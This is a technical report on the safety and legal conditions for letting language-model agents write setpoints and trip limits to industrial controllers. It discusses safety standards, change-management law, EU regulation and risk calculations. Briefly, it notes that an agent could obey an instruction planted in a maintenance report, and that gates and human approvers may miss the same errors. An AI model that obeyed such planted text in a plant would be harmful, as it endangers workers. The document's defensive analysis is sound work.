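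Engineering tools can also force an input, which means fixing it at a chosen value, so blocking the bypass command isn't enough. If somebody forces the vessel's temperature reading to 80 °C, the trip won't activate when the vessel reaches 110 °C, even though the bypass list is empty and the trip limit is correct. IEC 61511 allows forcing on a safety system in service only with procedures, access security, and an announcement or alarm.

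### Safety parameters on machines

The two most important standards for machines are ISO 13849-1, which covers the safety-related parts of a control system that act more than once a year, and IEC 62061, which has much the same scope for electrical controls. IEC (2026) lists edition 2.2 of IEC 62061, from March, as current.

A laser scanner monitors the floor around a machine and stops the machine when somebody enters a protected area. Software sets the shape of that area. *Funktionale Sicherheit von Maschinensteuerungen* (Hauke, Bömer and colleagues, 2025), a handbook from the German accident insurers' research institute, uses the scanner as an example of how hard some parameters are to check. An engineer can check a simple parameter with a quick functional test, but checking a complicated shape takes considerable effort. Testing a 12-metre boundary every 10 centimetres would take 120 tests.

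Clause 6.3 of ISO 13849-1 regulates the process of setting parameters as well as the result. It lists several sources of error, including faults in the setting tool, disturbances during transmission, faulty storage in the device and wrong entries by the user. The data must stay intact throughout the process. In practice, as Hauke and colleagues describe, the device sends the new values back to the user, who has to confirm them before they take effect. The manufacturer has to build in this protection and guard against unauthorised changes, and the user has to document the settings. The standard also has a separate subclause on verifying the setting tool, according to the contents list from DIN, the German standards body.

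The first edition of IEC 62061, from 2005, set out much the same process. It required a dedicated tool from the supplier, with its own name and version and protection against unauthorised changes. The designer had to guard against out-of-range values and corrupted or incomplete data, and engineers had to verify the resulting settings.

Manufacturers assume that the computer used for setting parameters can fail. SEW-Eurodrive's *Test concept and test procedure* states that neither the computer nor the setting tool for one of its drive safety modules is safety-related, so either may contain faults. The user identifies the module by entering the ID of its safety key, the tool checks whether the entries are plausible, and the process ends with an acceptance report for validating the safety functions. According to SEW-Eurodrive's *Safety parameters*, downloading the parameters also generates a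 checksum, and changing a setting clears the module's "validation" status, which makes an unvalidated change visible whoever made it. Neuron Automation warns that its programming software runs on an unsafe PC and that users must check whether the device has received the intended value.

A language model is one more unreliable component before the safety device. This process relies on somebody who knows the intended value independently of the computer, and a model that chose the value itself can't provide that check.

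According to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), clause 6.3 of the standard applies only to manual parameter setting by authorised persons, not to automated parameter setting. This exclusion doesn't ban automated setting, but a manufacturer can't cite the clause as evidence that an agent's changes are safe, and would have to justify them some other way. The standard's software section doesn't specifically address such agents either, as DGUV notes that it has no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence. An engineer who asks an agent for advice and then enters and confirms the value with the proper tool is probably still within the clause.

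### Rockwell's conditions for writing to a safety loop

Rockwell Automation's *HMI Considerations in Safety Systems* permits operators to change safety parameters from a panel, under conditions that apply many of the principles above. It distinguishes standard tags, named variables in the ordinary part of the controller, from safety tags, which the safety program uses. The panel never writes directly to a safety tag.

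| Condition | Could an agent meet it? |
|---|---|
| Only authorised, specially trained operators may write | No. A plant can authorise a software account, but the training condition concerns people |
| The operator who writes is responsible for the effect on the safety loop | No. A person would have to take responsibility for the agent's write |
| The plant documents which variables people may write | Yes. Engineers make the list, and a gate can enforce it |
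| A clear and complete procedure governs the change | Partly. A model usually follows a procedure, but it can skip or repeat a step |
| The new value goes to two standard tags, in separate commands | In form only. Two tool calls would do it, but both can contain the same mistake |
| The controller maps both tags to safety tags | Yes. Engineers program this beforehand, and it works the same for any sender |
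| Safety code checks that the values match and lie within range | Yes, for the same reason |
| The panel shows both values as read from the safety tags | Yes, if the panel reads them itself and does not show the agent's account of them |
| A trained operator checks by eye that both values are equal and correct | No |
| A trained operator acknowledges the values before they take effect | No. Software could send the command, but then nobody would have confirmed anything |
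| The plant tests every change as part of its safety assessment | Partly. An agent can draft the test, but somebody has to run it on the equipment |
| The plant records authorisation, impact analysis, execution, tests and revision | Mostly. An agent can draft everything except the authorisation |
| The panel software stays secured and maintained for SIL compliance after validation | Hardly. A new version of the model could behave differently from the one the plant tested |

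The double write loses most of its value when an agent sends the parameters. Suppose a safety engineer wants to lower a vessel's trip limit from 110 °C to 105 °C. A person who types the value twice will rarely make the same typing error both times. But an agent that leaves out the minus sign when applying the 5-degree change calculates 115 once and sends it twice. The two values match, and they also pass the range check if the permitted range is 100 to 120 °C. The panel correctly displays both values as 115, so only the person reading it can still catch the error.

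A range check can work better for a safety limit than for a setpoint because the dangerous direction is usually known. If the designers chose 110 °C as the highest safe limit, the safety code can refuse any higher value, such as 115 °C, whatever misunderstanding led the agent to propose it. A limit that is too low still causes needless shutdowns, but it doesn't let the vessel overheat.

Rockwell Automation requires process-safety changes to comply with IEC 61511 and changes on machines to comply with IEC 62061. The modification procedure in IEC 61511 applies regardless of how a parameter value reaches the controller.

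Under these conditions, an agent could at most fill in two fields and a person would do the rest, so it saves as little work as it does with a single familiar setpoint. It is more useful for the impact analysis and the records, which need no write access.

Rockwell places no restriction on reading safety data, since reading doesn't change how the safety system behaves. But heavy communication can affect the controller's availability and cause spurious trips, so its instructions advise against reading at the fastest possible rate. An agent that checks a value repeatedly while waiting for a result could therefore stop the plant without writing anything. Letting the agent read from a copy of the data, refreshed at a modest rate, avoids this.

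### New standards for AI and functional safety

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, addresses AI and functional safety together. It covers three uses:

- AI inside a safety function, such as a camera system that recognises a person and stops a robot
- conventional safety functions that keep AI-controlled equipment safe
- AI as a tool for designing safety functions

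An agent that writes setpoints on a vessel with a conventional trip falls under the second use. If it also writes the trip limit, it falls at least partly under the first, because its output determines how the safety function acts. An agent that drafts safety code falls under the third. A plant could use the same model in all three roles and need a different safety argument for each.

TR 5469 is a technical report that describes risk factors, methods and processes. A plant can't claim compliance with it as it could with a standard that sets requirements. ISO and IEC are developing a three-part successor, the TS 22440 series. ISO/IEC registered part 1, on requirements, as a project in May 2024. Part 2 gives guidance on the same three uses, according to BSI's *New Work Item Proposal*, and includes general considerations on how security threats can affect the safety of an AI system. It applies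 to all types of AI unless it specifies otherwise, but its specific details are about machine learning. For part 3, on examples, ISO/IEC lists 11 April 2026 as the close of comments or voting on the committee draft, so further drafting and voting still had to follow.

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 applies until the third edition appears. IEC lists the final draft of the third edition's software part as registered on 1 June 2026. According to Genorma's summary of the first part, the new edition has more detailed requirements for people's competence and for the independence of those who carry out safety assurance. Both would affect who may review an agent's work.

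According to IEC, the new software part also has a separate annex on "data driven systems". In the 2010 edition, this term refers to systems in which configuration data adapts general software to a particular plant. The summary of the third edition gives no indication that the new annex deals with language models. The annex could still matter to a plant with an agent, because a trip limit is configuration data.

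### A bounded write path or none

Some engineers would let AI support a safety function if a conventional layer limits what it can do. The most convincing version lets the AI make the protection stricter but never looser. Suppose a model sees signs that a batch is reacting faster than usual and proposes a lower trip limit. Conventional safety logic could then use

active trip limit = the lower of 110 °C and the model's proposal, but never below 100 °C

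If the model proposes 130 degrees, the limit stays at 110. If it proposes 40, the limit is 100, which is 10 degrees above the vessel's normal range. The model therefore cannot weaken the original protection, and a good proposal would let the controller stop a runaway reaction earlier.

That argument applies to the number but not to the connection that carries it. Someone also has to show that the connection can't reach any other safety variable, that a flood of messages can't slow the safety controller, and that an intruder can't use the connection to load a program. An earlier shutdown can also be dangerous because it leads to another start-up, and the Bayer explosion happened during a start-up. If the model causes frequent needless trips, operators will also want to bypass the safety function. Clause 5.2.3 of ISO 13849-1 requires designers to minimise that motive.

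Under the stricter view, an agent should have no write path to the safety system. None of the standards discussed here contains this rule for AI. Hauke and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for remote access, which clause 5.2.4 of ISO 13849-1 covers. The safety part must normally keep working without restriction while somebody is connected. Designers typically separate it from the machine's ordinary controller, so that a remote user can read production data and adjust recipes without affecting the safety functions. A remote user who needs only data can have a one-way connection instead. An agent could take the remote user's place in either design.

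For trip limits, the stricter view is more convincing, mainly because a write path would save little time. If a plant changes ten limits a year and each takes five minutes to enter and confirm, automating the entry saves less than an hour a year. Proving the connection safe and securing it for the life of the plant would each take far longer. A company that wants a model to tighten trip limits during a batch has more to gain, but it should treat the model's input as part of the safety system's design rather than as a convenience for operators.

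On machines that switch often between products, engineers could validate several sets of safety parameters in advance, for example a low speed limit for work with the guard open and a high one for production, and let an agent choose between them without writing any values itself. But according to DGUV, ISO 13849-1 treats the selection of an operating mode as a safety function if it switches other safety functions on or off. An agent that made this choice would therefore be performing a safety function. The agent could instead request the production mode, and the safety controller would grant the request only if its own sensors showed that the guard was closed and nobody was inside.

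## What change procedures, official guidance and law require

An operator can lower a vessel's setpoint from 80 to 70 °C as part of running the plant, but raising its trip limit from 110 to 112 °C is a modification, so an engineer must first complete the plant's management-of-change procedure. The controller handles both changes the same way, by writing a number to an address. An agent's write needs only the approval the plant has chosen for that variable if it counts as operation, but it needs a documented review beforehand if it counts as modification.

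### Operation or modification

*Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, a rule from the US workplace-safety agency OSHA (section 1910.119 of the federal code), requires written procedures to manage changes to "process chemicals, technology, equipment, and procedures". It exempts a replacement in kind, which OSHA defines as one that satisfies the design specification. A new valve of the same type and rating is the usual example. SAFTENG's *Replacement in Kind… is it really?*, an article on a practitioner's site, notes that neither OSHA nor the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) defined "change".

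Other parts of the rule fill much of that gap. The employer has to write down safe upper and lower limits for items such as temperatures, pressures and flows, which OSHA lists as information about the technology of the process. The operating procedures also have to cover operating limits, the consequences of deviating from them and the steps to correct a deviation. A setpoint within these limits changes neither the technology nor the procedures, while a setpoint outside them departs from at least one. Appendix C to the rule, which is guidance, also states that operators need the freedom to run the process within its established parameters and that operation outside them requires a reviewed and approved change.

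A plant with an agent may hold limits for the same variable in its process safety information, its operating procedure and the gate. Suppose the procedure allows 65 to 80 °C in one recipe step, but somebody has configured the gate with the vessel's overall range of 70 to 90 °C. The agent could then write 85 °C, the gate would accept it, and the plant would be operating outside its own procedure without any review. Comparing the gate's limits with the written procedures line by line finds such mismatches before the agent writes a value that the procedure doesn't allow.

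Some variables have no written limits. Few operating procedures give a range for a tuning constant, for example. An engineer should document limits for these variables before the agent gets access, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a change to one of them counts as operation or modification. Limits also depend on the operating phase. OSHA requires separate procedures for start-up, normal operation, temporary operation, emergencies and shutdown, so a value that is ordinary in one phase may lie outside the procedure in another.

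### Connecting the agent

Installing the agent is a modification even if all its later writes stay within limits. It puts new software between a person's decision and the controller, adds a network connection, and changes the procedure for adjusting the vessel. CISA and its partners write that integrating an AI system into an existing plant network inevitably creates new failure states, and that the plant's safety and incident procedures should cover them.

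Having an agent enter setpoints instead of an operator is arguably not a replacement in kind, even if the controller receives the same values. The hazard study considered the operator's mistakes, but not that an agent might run a command twice after misreading a software reply, or obey a sentence planted in a maintenance report. The agent may also write to the controller far more often. If an operator changes a setpoint twice a shift and the agent changes it twice an hour, the safety system could face more demands than its designers assumed.

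*Does OSHA Management of Change Matter If I Don't Run a Refinery*, an article by the US law firm Fisher Phillips, describes a 2009 OSHA memorandum under which staffing changes and reorganisations can also require management of change. Giving part of an operator's job to software, and perhaps having one fewer operator on the night shift, looks like a change of this kind.

### What a change review has to cover

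OSHA requires the procedure to address, before any change, the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety and health, modifications to operating procedures, the time period for the change, and the authorisation it needs. The employer must also inform and train the people whose work the change affects before the affected part of the process starts up, and update the process safety information and operating procedures where the change alters them. The entries below are examples for the heated vessel, which has an alarm at 95 °C and a trip at 110 °C.

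| Requirement | Connecting the agent | Raising the alarm limit to 97 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Technical basis | What the agent does better than existing software | Why the alarm keeps sounding at 95 °C |
| Safety and health | New causes of a wrong setpoint, such as a lost minus sign | 13 minutes from alarm to trip instead of 15, at 1 °C per minute |
| Operating procedures | How to request a change, approve it and switch the agent off | The temperature at which the operator must act |
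| Time period | A three-month trial, then a new decision | Until the new sensor is in place |
| Authorisation | The process engineer and the safety officer | The supervisor and the safety officer |
| Information and training | Operators on every shift, maintenance staff, contractors | Operators on every shift |
| Records | Network drawings, hazard study, procedures | Alarm list, hazard study, procedures |

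Changing a setpoint from 80 to 70 °C requires none of this if 70 °C is within the limits for that step. The review took place when engineers set the limits, so the change needs only the plant's normal approval and a log entry.

For the alarm, the most useful thing to ask about is probably the technical basis for the change. If a drifting sensor causes the false alarms, the plant should replace the sensor, and a higher limit is at best a stopgap. The time period matters too if the higher limit is temporary. When someone approves 97 °C "until Friday", software should restore 95 °C on Friday, or that person should at least get a reminder that doesn't depend on the agent. The two lost minutes may be harmless, but small increases in the limit add up, so the reviewer needs the alarm's whole history as well as the latest proposal.

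An agent can draft all seven entries on the form in a minute. This saves work, but the effort used to discourage people from proposing changes they didn't much need, and it gave reviewers some evidence that the proposer had thought about the change. Reviewers will have to ask for the trend data and the calculation behind even a well-written entry.

OSHA also requires a safety review before start-up if a modification is significant enough to change the process safety information. Adding the agent alone might not require this review, but adding an interlock to guard against its errors would, because the process safety information includes safety systems. Plants must also update the hazard study at least every five years. A plant that connected an agent one year after its last study and waited until the next one to assess it could run for four years with a study that omits the agent.

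If an agent's write causes a near miss that could reasonably have led to a catastrophic release, the employer has to start an investigation within 48 hours and keep the report for five years. The investigators will need the operator's request, the text the model received, its tool calls and the gate's decisions. Many software systems delete such logs after a few weeks, so the plant has to arrange beforehand to keep them.

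The rule covers processes with listed chemicals above threshold quantities and, with some exceptions, processes with at least 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) of flammable gas or liquid in one location. It remains in the 13 August 2026 edition of the online federal code, in eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*. EPA has a parallel rule with the same five considerations, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Management of change*. Neither rule has an exemption for changes proposed by software.

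### Changes to the safety system under IEC 61511

IEC 61511 adds requirements for trip limits and anything else in the safety system. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems* quotes subclause 5.2.6.2.2 of the 2004 US version, which requires procedures to initiate, document, review, implement and approve every change to the safety system other than a like-for-like replacement. Clause 17 of the 2003 text covers modification in more detail and requires engineers to analyse how a change would affect functional safety before they make it. If it would have an effect, they must return to the earliest design stage it affects, which may be the hazard study. Nobody may start the work without authorisation.

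With a trip at 112 °C, heat stored in the steel could still bring the vessel to 118 °C, where its contents become dangerous, so the proposal should fail the analysis.

The alarm normally sits in the basic control system, where this clause doesn't apply directly. But the designers may have counted on the alarm and the operator's response to it when they chose the trip's integrity level. If so, raising the alarm setpoint undermines an assumption behind the safety system's specification, and the engineers should check whether the trip still provides enough protection. An agent that considered only where the alarm sits in the controller would miss this.

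### A new model version or a new prompt

None of these change rules mentions language models, so each plant has to decide whether a new version of the model is a change. The test for a replacement in kind is useful because it depends on whether the replacement meets the design specification. If the specification names one version of one model, any other version is a change. If it allows any model that passes a set of tests, a new version that passes would meet it, so the decision depends on how good the tests are. A plant with no specification for its agent has nothing to compare the new version with and should treat every update as a change.

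Prompts deserve the same treatment. Adding one line to the prompt stopped the drift in Rosenthal's distillation tests, and a different line could introduce a fault. In a design like Hofmann and colleagues', an added line may also give the agent access to another machine. Engineers would not let somebody edit a tuning constant in a text file without a record, and a prompt can affect the process at least as much.

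How thorough the review has to be depends on what the plant relies on for safety. If the gate and the controller keep the vessel safe whatever value the model sends, a new model can reduce product quality but can't make the plant more dangerous, so a short review may be enough. If the agent is allowed to make some writes without approval because it did well in testing, the new version must also do well in testing before it gets the same permission. A company that expects to change models every few months should therefore base its safety argument on the gate, which it rarely needs to change.

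A provider that hosts the model can update it overnight or withdraw the tested version without anyone at the plant making a change. CISA and its partners advise owners to ask vendors whether the product can run on site and without continuous access to the vendor's cloud. They also advise owners to keep control over switching AI features off, and want vendors to disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. A contract could also require notice of every model update and let the plant keep the old version until it has finished its review.

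CISA and its partners warn that changes to a production process can make a model less accurate. The template for ordinary plant changes should therefore include a check that the agent's prompt, limits and tests still fit, even when the model itself has not changed. For example, if an 800-litre vessel replaces a 500-litre one, every rule the agent has remembered about heating times will be wrong.

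### The guidance of December 2025

CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and seven other agencies, representing seven countries in all, published guidance on AI in operational technology on 3 December 2025. They advise that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, because it may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information.

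The agencies define safety as functional safety but don't say what a safety decision is. Setting a trip limit, bypassing an interlock or deciding that a vessel is safe to open must count as one. Lowering a setpoint within a range that engineers have already judged safe probably does not, because they made the safety decision when they chose the range. If the range is so wide that only the model's choice of setpoint keeps the process out of danger, then every setpoint is a safety decision, even if the plant doesn't call it one.

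The advice on control in general is weaker. The guidance says owners should "limit" active control by AI without a person in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays, but it does not ban it. AI recommendations can go through the existing change-management process. When AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them, so the agencies urge caution and suggest using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to determine when a person steps in. An agent that may change a setpoint by up to 2 °C on its own, but must ask before making a larger change, would fit this advice if changes of up to 2 °C are harmless.

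The logs should identify the AI separately from ordinary users and machines. An agent that writes under an operator's name or the OPC UA server's general account doesn't meet this recommendation. An account shared by several agents doesn't meet it either if investigators later need to know which one acted.

Processes that use AI also need a way to return to conventional automation or manual control, with thresholds that trigger the switch. If an agent only writes setpoints, the control loop keeps running when the agent stops, but it uses the last setpoint it received, and a wrong setpoint may be the reason for stopping the agent. The fallback therefore needs the same rule as the gate for restoring values or calling an operator. The plant could also withdraw the agent's write access automatically, for instance after three refused writes in an hour.

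The guidance warns that heavy reliance on AI may erode the skills staff need when it fails, and recommends training them to check its output against other evidence, including their own senses. Running one shift a month manually, without the agent, would keep those skills in use and show whether the written fallback procedure works.

The agencies want owners to ask first whether an established technology would meet the need. For a single familiar setpoint, an entry field on the operator's screen is usually enough. The agencies recommend testing the AI on separate infrastructure, then on more realistic equipment outside production, and only after that in the plant.

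All of this guidance is voluntary. The agencies "encourage" owners and operators to follow the principles, and ignoring them does not in itself break the law. A regulator or court could still use the December document as evidence of what a careful operator would have known. US agencies added security advice in 2026, including an August warning about Siemens controllers and October guidance from NSA on zero trust.

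### The EU Machinery Regulation

European law addresses the subject mainly through product rules. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, sets health and safety requirements that a machine must meet when a manufacturer sells it or a company builds it for its own use. The regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027 and replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) from EUROGIP, a French body that follows occupational risks in Europe.

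Several of its requirements matter for a machine that accepts an agent's writes. If the machine works under different conditions, people must be able to select and adjust those conditions safely and reliably. Protective devices must not be easy to bypass, and must be adjustable only by an intentional action. A light curtain would probably not meet this last requirement if an agent could change its range as a side effect of another request.

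Section 1.1.9 of the requirements covers protection against corruption, meaning accidental or deliberate interference with the software and data that the machine's safety depends on. A connected device must not create a hazardous situation, and the machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software or configuration, legitimate or not. Section 1.2.1 sets requirements for the safety and reliability of control systems. A manufacturer can use a recognised European cybersecurity certificate to show compliance with both sections, as far as the certificate covers them. A plant could also check an agent's log against the machine's record of interventions, and would need to explain any change that appears in only one of them.

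The regulation is strictest about what it calls self-evolving behaviour, which IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes*, from a trade organisation, describes as the decisive point for AI in machines. The regulation lists safety components and embedded systems whose behaviour evolves through machine learning, where they ensure a safety function. Their manufacturer can't simply declare that the product complies, because every permitted procedure involves a notified body, an independent organisation authorised to assess products. An agent that chose the safety scanner's protected area could fall into this category, but one that only changes a coating speed does not, because it ensures no safety function.

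A manufacturer could argue that a language model's behaviour is fixed and does not evolve, because its weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same until somebody installs a new version. That argument is much weaker for an agent that stores notes from earlier jobs and acts on them later.

### When a plant becomes the manufacturer

A company that buys a machine and connects an agent to it may take on the manufacturer's duties. This happens if the company makes a "substantial modification", which is defined more narrowly than OSHA's idea of a change. The modification can be physical or digital. It must be one the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, and it must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. That hazard or risk must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the existing safety control system, or additional measures for stability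 or mechanical strength.

| What the plant does to a packaging line | Probable result |
|---|---|
| An agent changes the conveyor speed within the manufacturer's range | Ordinary use |
| The plant connects an agent, and the existing guards and speed limits still suffice | A modification, but not a substantial one |
| The plant connects an agent that can start the line remotely, and people now need a laser scanner tied into the safety controller | A substantial modification |
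| The plant raises the maximum speed so far that the frame needs reinforcing | A substantial modification |

In the last two cases, the company counts as the manufacturer of the modified machine. It has to carry out the conformity assessment and declare on its sole responsibility that the machine meets the requirements. If the modification affects the safety of only one machine in a larger line, these duties cover only that machine.

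A plant can't avoid the duties by leaving out the laser scanner, because the definition depends on whether the new risk requires the device, not on whether the plant installs it. It can avoid them by designing the connection so that no new protection is needed, for example by letting the agent change the speed but not start the line. The plant should keep the risk assessment that led to this conclusion, since it would have to explain the decision after an accident.

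### The AI Act after the 2026 Omnibus

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, puts its heaviest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and changed the Act's dates and its treatment of machinery.

Machinery had been subject to both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act's high-risk rules. The Omnibus moved it to a part of the Act's product list where only a few of the Act's articles apply directly. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, documentation, logs, quality management and monitoring after sale. These additions must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP cautions that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Pressure equipment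 stayed in the other part of the list, so an agent that serves as a safety component of a pressurised vessel could still face the Act's high-risk duties from 2 August 2028.

An agent's legal classification depends largely on whether it counts as a safety component. A system used solely for performance optimisation, automation or convenience, in ways unrelated to safety, doesn't qualify, but any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety does, whatever its purpose. For example, an agent that optimises a conveyor's speed is probably a safety component if a wrong value could throw heavy boxes onto a walkway. It probably isn't one if the safety controller keeps people safe at any speed the agent can set, so that a wrong value damages boxes at worst. Limits in the gate and the controller may therefore affect the agent's legal classification as well as the risk. This is an interpretation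 of a text that is only a few months old, and official guidelines or a court could read it differently.

An agent that is a safety component of a product is high-risk only if the product also requires third-party assessment. Manufacturers internally assess machines that aren't on the Machinery Regulation's special list, so an agent on an ordinary conveyor shouldn't become high-risk by this route.

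The Act treats critical infrastructure separately, and its high-risk duties apply there earlier, from 2 December 2027. They cover AI systems intended as safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, among other uses. An agent that sets the dose of sodium hydroxide at a waterworks could be such a component, since wrongly dosed water can reach people's taps. An agent at a private chemical plant doesn't fall into this category merely because the plant's process is dangerous.

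A system already in service before its date is exempt from the high-risk duties until its design changes significantly. If public authorities use the system, as at a municipal waterworks, the provider and the operator must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The Omnibus doesn't specify whether replacing an agent's language model counts as a significant design change. The exemption gives operators a reason to postpone updates, even if the new model makes fewer errors.

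A plant that builds its own agent from a general-purpose model should also check whether it counts as the provider under the Act. A company that turns an AI system into a high-risk one takes over the provider's duties. The original provider normally has to help with documentation and technical access, unless it clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Without that help, the plant would have to document a model it knows little about.

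Every company that uses AI professionally must already take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, whatever the system's risk class. The Omnibus removed any suggestion that the company has to guarantee a particular level of literacy. Training for operators who approve an agent's writes could cover sign errors, repeated calls and planted instructions.

### What binds and what advises

| Text | Force | Date |
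|---|---|---|
| OSHA's rule and EPA's parallel rule | Law for the US processes they cover | In force |
| IEC 61511 | A standard, binding only through laws, contracts or permits | In force as a standard |
| The agencies' guidance | Advice | Published 3 December 2025 |
| Machinery Regulation | Law for manufacturers and for anyone who substantially modifies a machine | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
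| AI Act, staff literacy | Law for providers and users of AI | In force |
| AI Act, critical infrastructure | Law for high-risk systems | Applies from 2 December 2027 |
| AI requirements for machinery | Law once the Commission adopts them | Must apply by 2 August 2028 |

Standards can matter in law even where no statute names them. OSHA requires employers to document that their equipment complies with recognised and generally accepted good engineering practices. A plant that disregards IEC 61511 would have to show which other recognised practice it followed. In Europe, before the Omnibus passed, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advised manufacturers that they must carry out risk assessments based on current technical standards until harmonised standards for AI exist. It said they must also consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

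These texts don't require many factories to review a setpoint change. A US bakery that lets an agent change oven temperatures probably has no listed chemicals above the thresholds, so OSHA's change rule doesn't apply to it. In Europe, the Machinery Regulation covers the design of a bakery's machines and any substantial modification, but not each new temperature. Such a factory can still adopt the five considerations voluntarily, and for an agent with write access to a dozen setpoints, they would fit on two pages.

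## How much evidence a safety claim would need

The rules on plant changes and machinery don't set a maximum error rate for an agent. A company that wants an agent to write to its controllers must choose that limit itself and show that the agent stays below it. In other hazardous industries, engineers present this kind of demonstration in a document called a safety case.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

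A safety case starts with a claim that something is safe under stated conditions, such as "the agent can safely change the temperature setpoint of vessel 3 during normal production". It also includes evidence (test results, calculations and records) and an argument for why that evidence supports the claim.

A safety case can easily omit the argument that links its evidence to its claim. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises an AI safety case that goes from evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack, with no reasoning in between. If the evidence is that a plant's agent made no errors in 1,500 test commands, the safety case also needs an argument that those commands resemble the ones operators will give and that the error rate they indicate is low enough.

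The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and engineers keep them up to date from the start of design until the system goes out of service. Feakins and colleagues object that AI developers tend to write theirs at the end, from tests of a finished model. They point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, and that test planes not crashing is only part of the case. An agent's safety case should include the decisions to keep the trip separate and the permitted range narrow, as well as the test scores.

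*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) proposes a safety-case template that covers the whole system around an AI, whether the AI is a narrow tool or a general-purpose model. Researchers have published safety cases for machine learning in vehicles, including one, cited in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), for a component of a car's pedestrian emergency braking system. There appears to be no published safety case for a language-model agent that writes to industrial controllers, though a company may have an unpublished one.

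### A worked example

Process engineers often calculate accident frequencies with layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA). They estimate how often an initiating event occurs, then multiply by the probability that each protection layer fails to stop it. According to the consultancy Process Improvement Institute (2011), each layer must be independent of the initiating event and of the other layers, capable of stopping the event, kept in working order, and proven to achieve the claimed probability of failure.

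In this example, an agent changes setpoints on one vessel with one trip.

| Quantity | Figure | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Writes per year | 5,000 | Assumed |
| Wrong writes | 5.6% | Hofmann and colleagues' test of five models |
| Wrong writes that could be hazardous | 1% | Assumed |
| Hazardous writes that the gate misses | 1 in 10 | Assumed |
| Of those, writes that the approver also misses | 1 in 10 | Assumed |
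| PFD of the safety system | 0.01 | Assumed |
| Tolerable frequency of the accident | 1 in 100,000 years | Assumed |

The calculation takes two lines:

5,000 × 0.056 × 0.01 = 2.8 hazardous writes a year

2.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00028 accidents a year

That is one accident in about 3,600 years, or 28 times the tolerable frequency. If nothing else changes, the agent's wrong-write rate has to fall from 5.6% to 0.2% to reach the tolerable frequency.

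The result depends heavily on the target. Ed Marszal of the safety consultancy Kenexis says in a podcast on IEC 61511 that some countries set numerical limits on fatal accidents, while the United States leaves the decision to companies. In their worked examples, Lundteigen and colleagues use a target of one event in 10,000 years, and King, in *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode*, uses one event in a million years. With King's target, the agent could make a wrong write only 0.02% of the time.

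When several causes can lead to the same accident, a company may also have to divide its target among them. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) discusses how to calculate the required risk reduction in such cases. If a stuck steam valve, a failed sensor and operators' typing errors already account for three quarters of the target, the agent's permitted rate falls from 0.2% to 0.05%.

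The 1% is probably the least certain figure in the table. Hofmann and colleagues' test can't provide it, so it has to come from the hazard study. The team also has to avoid counting the gate twice. If only 1% of wrong writes are hazardous because the gate blocks the rest, the team can't claim another factor of 10 for the gate in the next line.

### Writing without a gate or an approver

If the agent writes directly to the controller, all 2.8 hazardous writes a year become demands on the safety system. That is high-demand operation, where multiplying by the PFD overstates the accident frequency. King gives a formula for a safety function with a single channel:

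H = λ × (1 − e^(−D × T / 2))

H is the accident frequency, λ the safety function's dangerous failure rate, D the demand rate and T the time between tests. For the trip in this example, λ is 0.02 a year. With a yearly test and 2.8 demands a year, the formula gives about 0.015 accidents a year, or one every 66 years, which is about 1,500 times the tolerable frequency.

Halving the agent's error rate would reduce the accident frequency by only a third, because even at 1.4 demands a year, a demand will often reveal a failed trip before the next test does. A correction to the 2016 standard (IEC, 2016) adds a note that engineers should normally use the continuous-mode criteria (failures per hour) for high-demand functions.

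A plant can enter high-demand operation without its staff noticing. Figures that King collected from specialists suggest that up to 10% of safety functions in the process industries may already be in this mode, and King writes that many practitioners don't recognise it. If a company plans to remove the approval step because the agent has worked well, it should therefore recalculate the demand rate first.

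### When the gate and the approver miss the same writes

The worked example assumes that the approver catches nine in ten of the hazardous writes that the gate missed, but those are the difficult ones. The gate and the approver would both catch a setpoint of 850 °C, so the approver's record with obvious errors is little evidence that the approver would catch a setpoint of 90 °C that is wrong only at the current step of the recipe.

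| Share of the gate's misses that the approver also misses | Wrong-write rate that meets the target |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 0.04% |
| 100% | 0.02% |

In the last row, the approver adds no protection. This can happen if both checks rely on the same faulty information. Suppose the vessel's temperature sensor is stuck at 78 °C while the contents are at 88 °C. The gate's plant-state check uses the 78 °C reading, and the approver's screen shows the same value. Marszal gives a similar example from process plants, in which two flow transmitters have separate connections to a pipe, but the same fluid plugs both connections.

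IEC (2003) requires designers to assess whether protection layers are independent of each other, technically diverse and physically separate, and whether a common cause could disable several of them. Independence is hard to show when the layers rely on people. In slides, Britain's Health and Safety Laboratory (2016) warns that operators perform both control and risk-reduction tasks, and that significant dependence between layers violates the method's assumptions.

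Adding a second copy of the same model as a checker doesn't solve the problem. Under the 2016 edition of IEC 61511, a hot backup controller doesn't count as independent of the primary one, because the two share components such as firmware. Two copies of a language model have even more in common.

### The most that IEC 61511 allows a plant to claim

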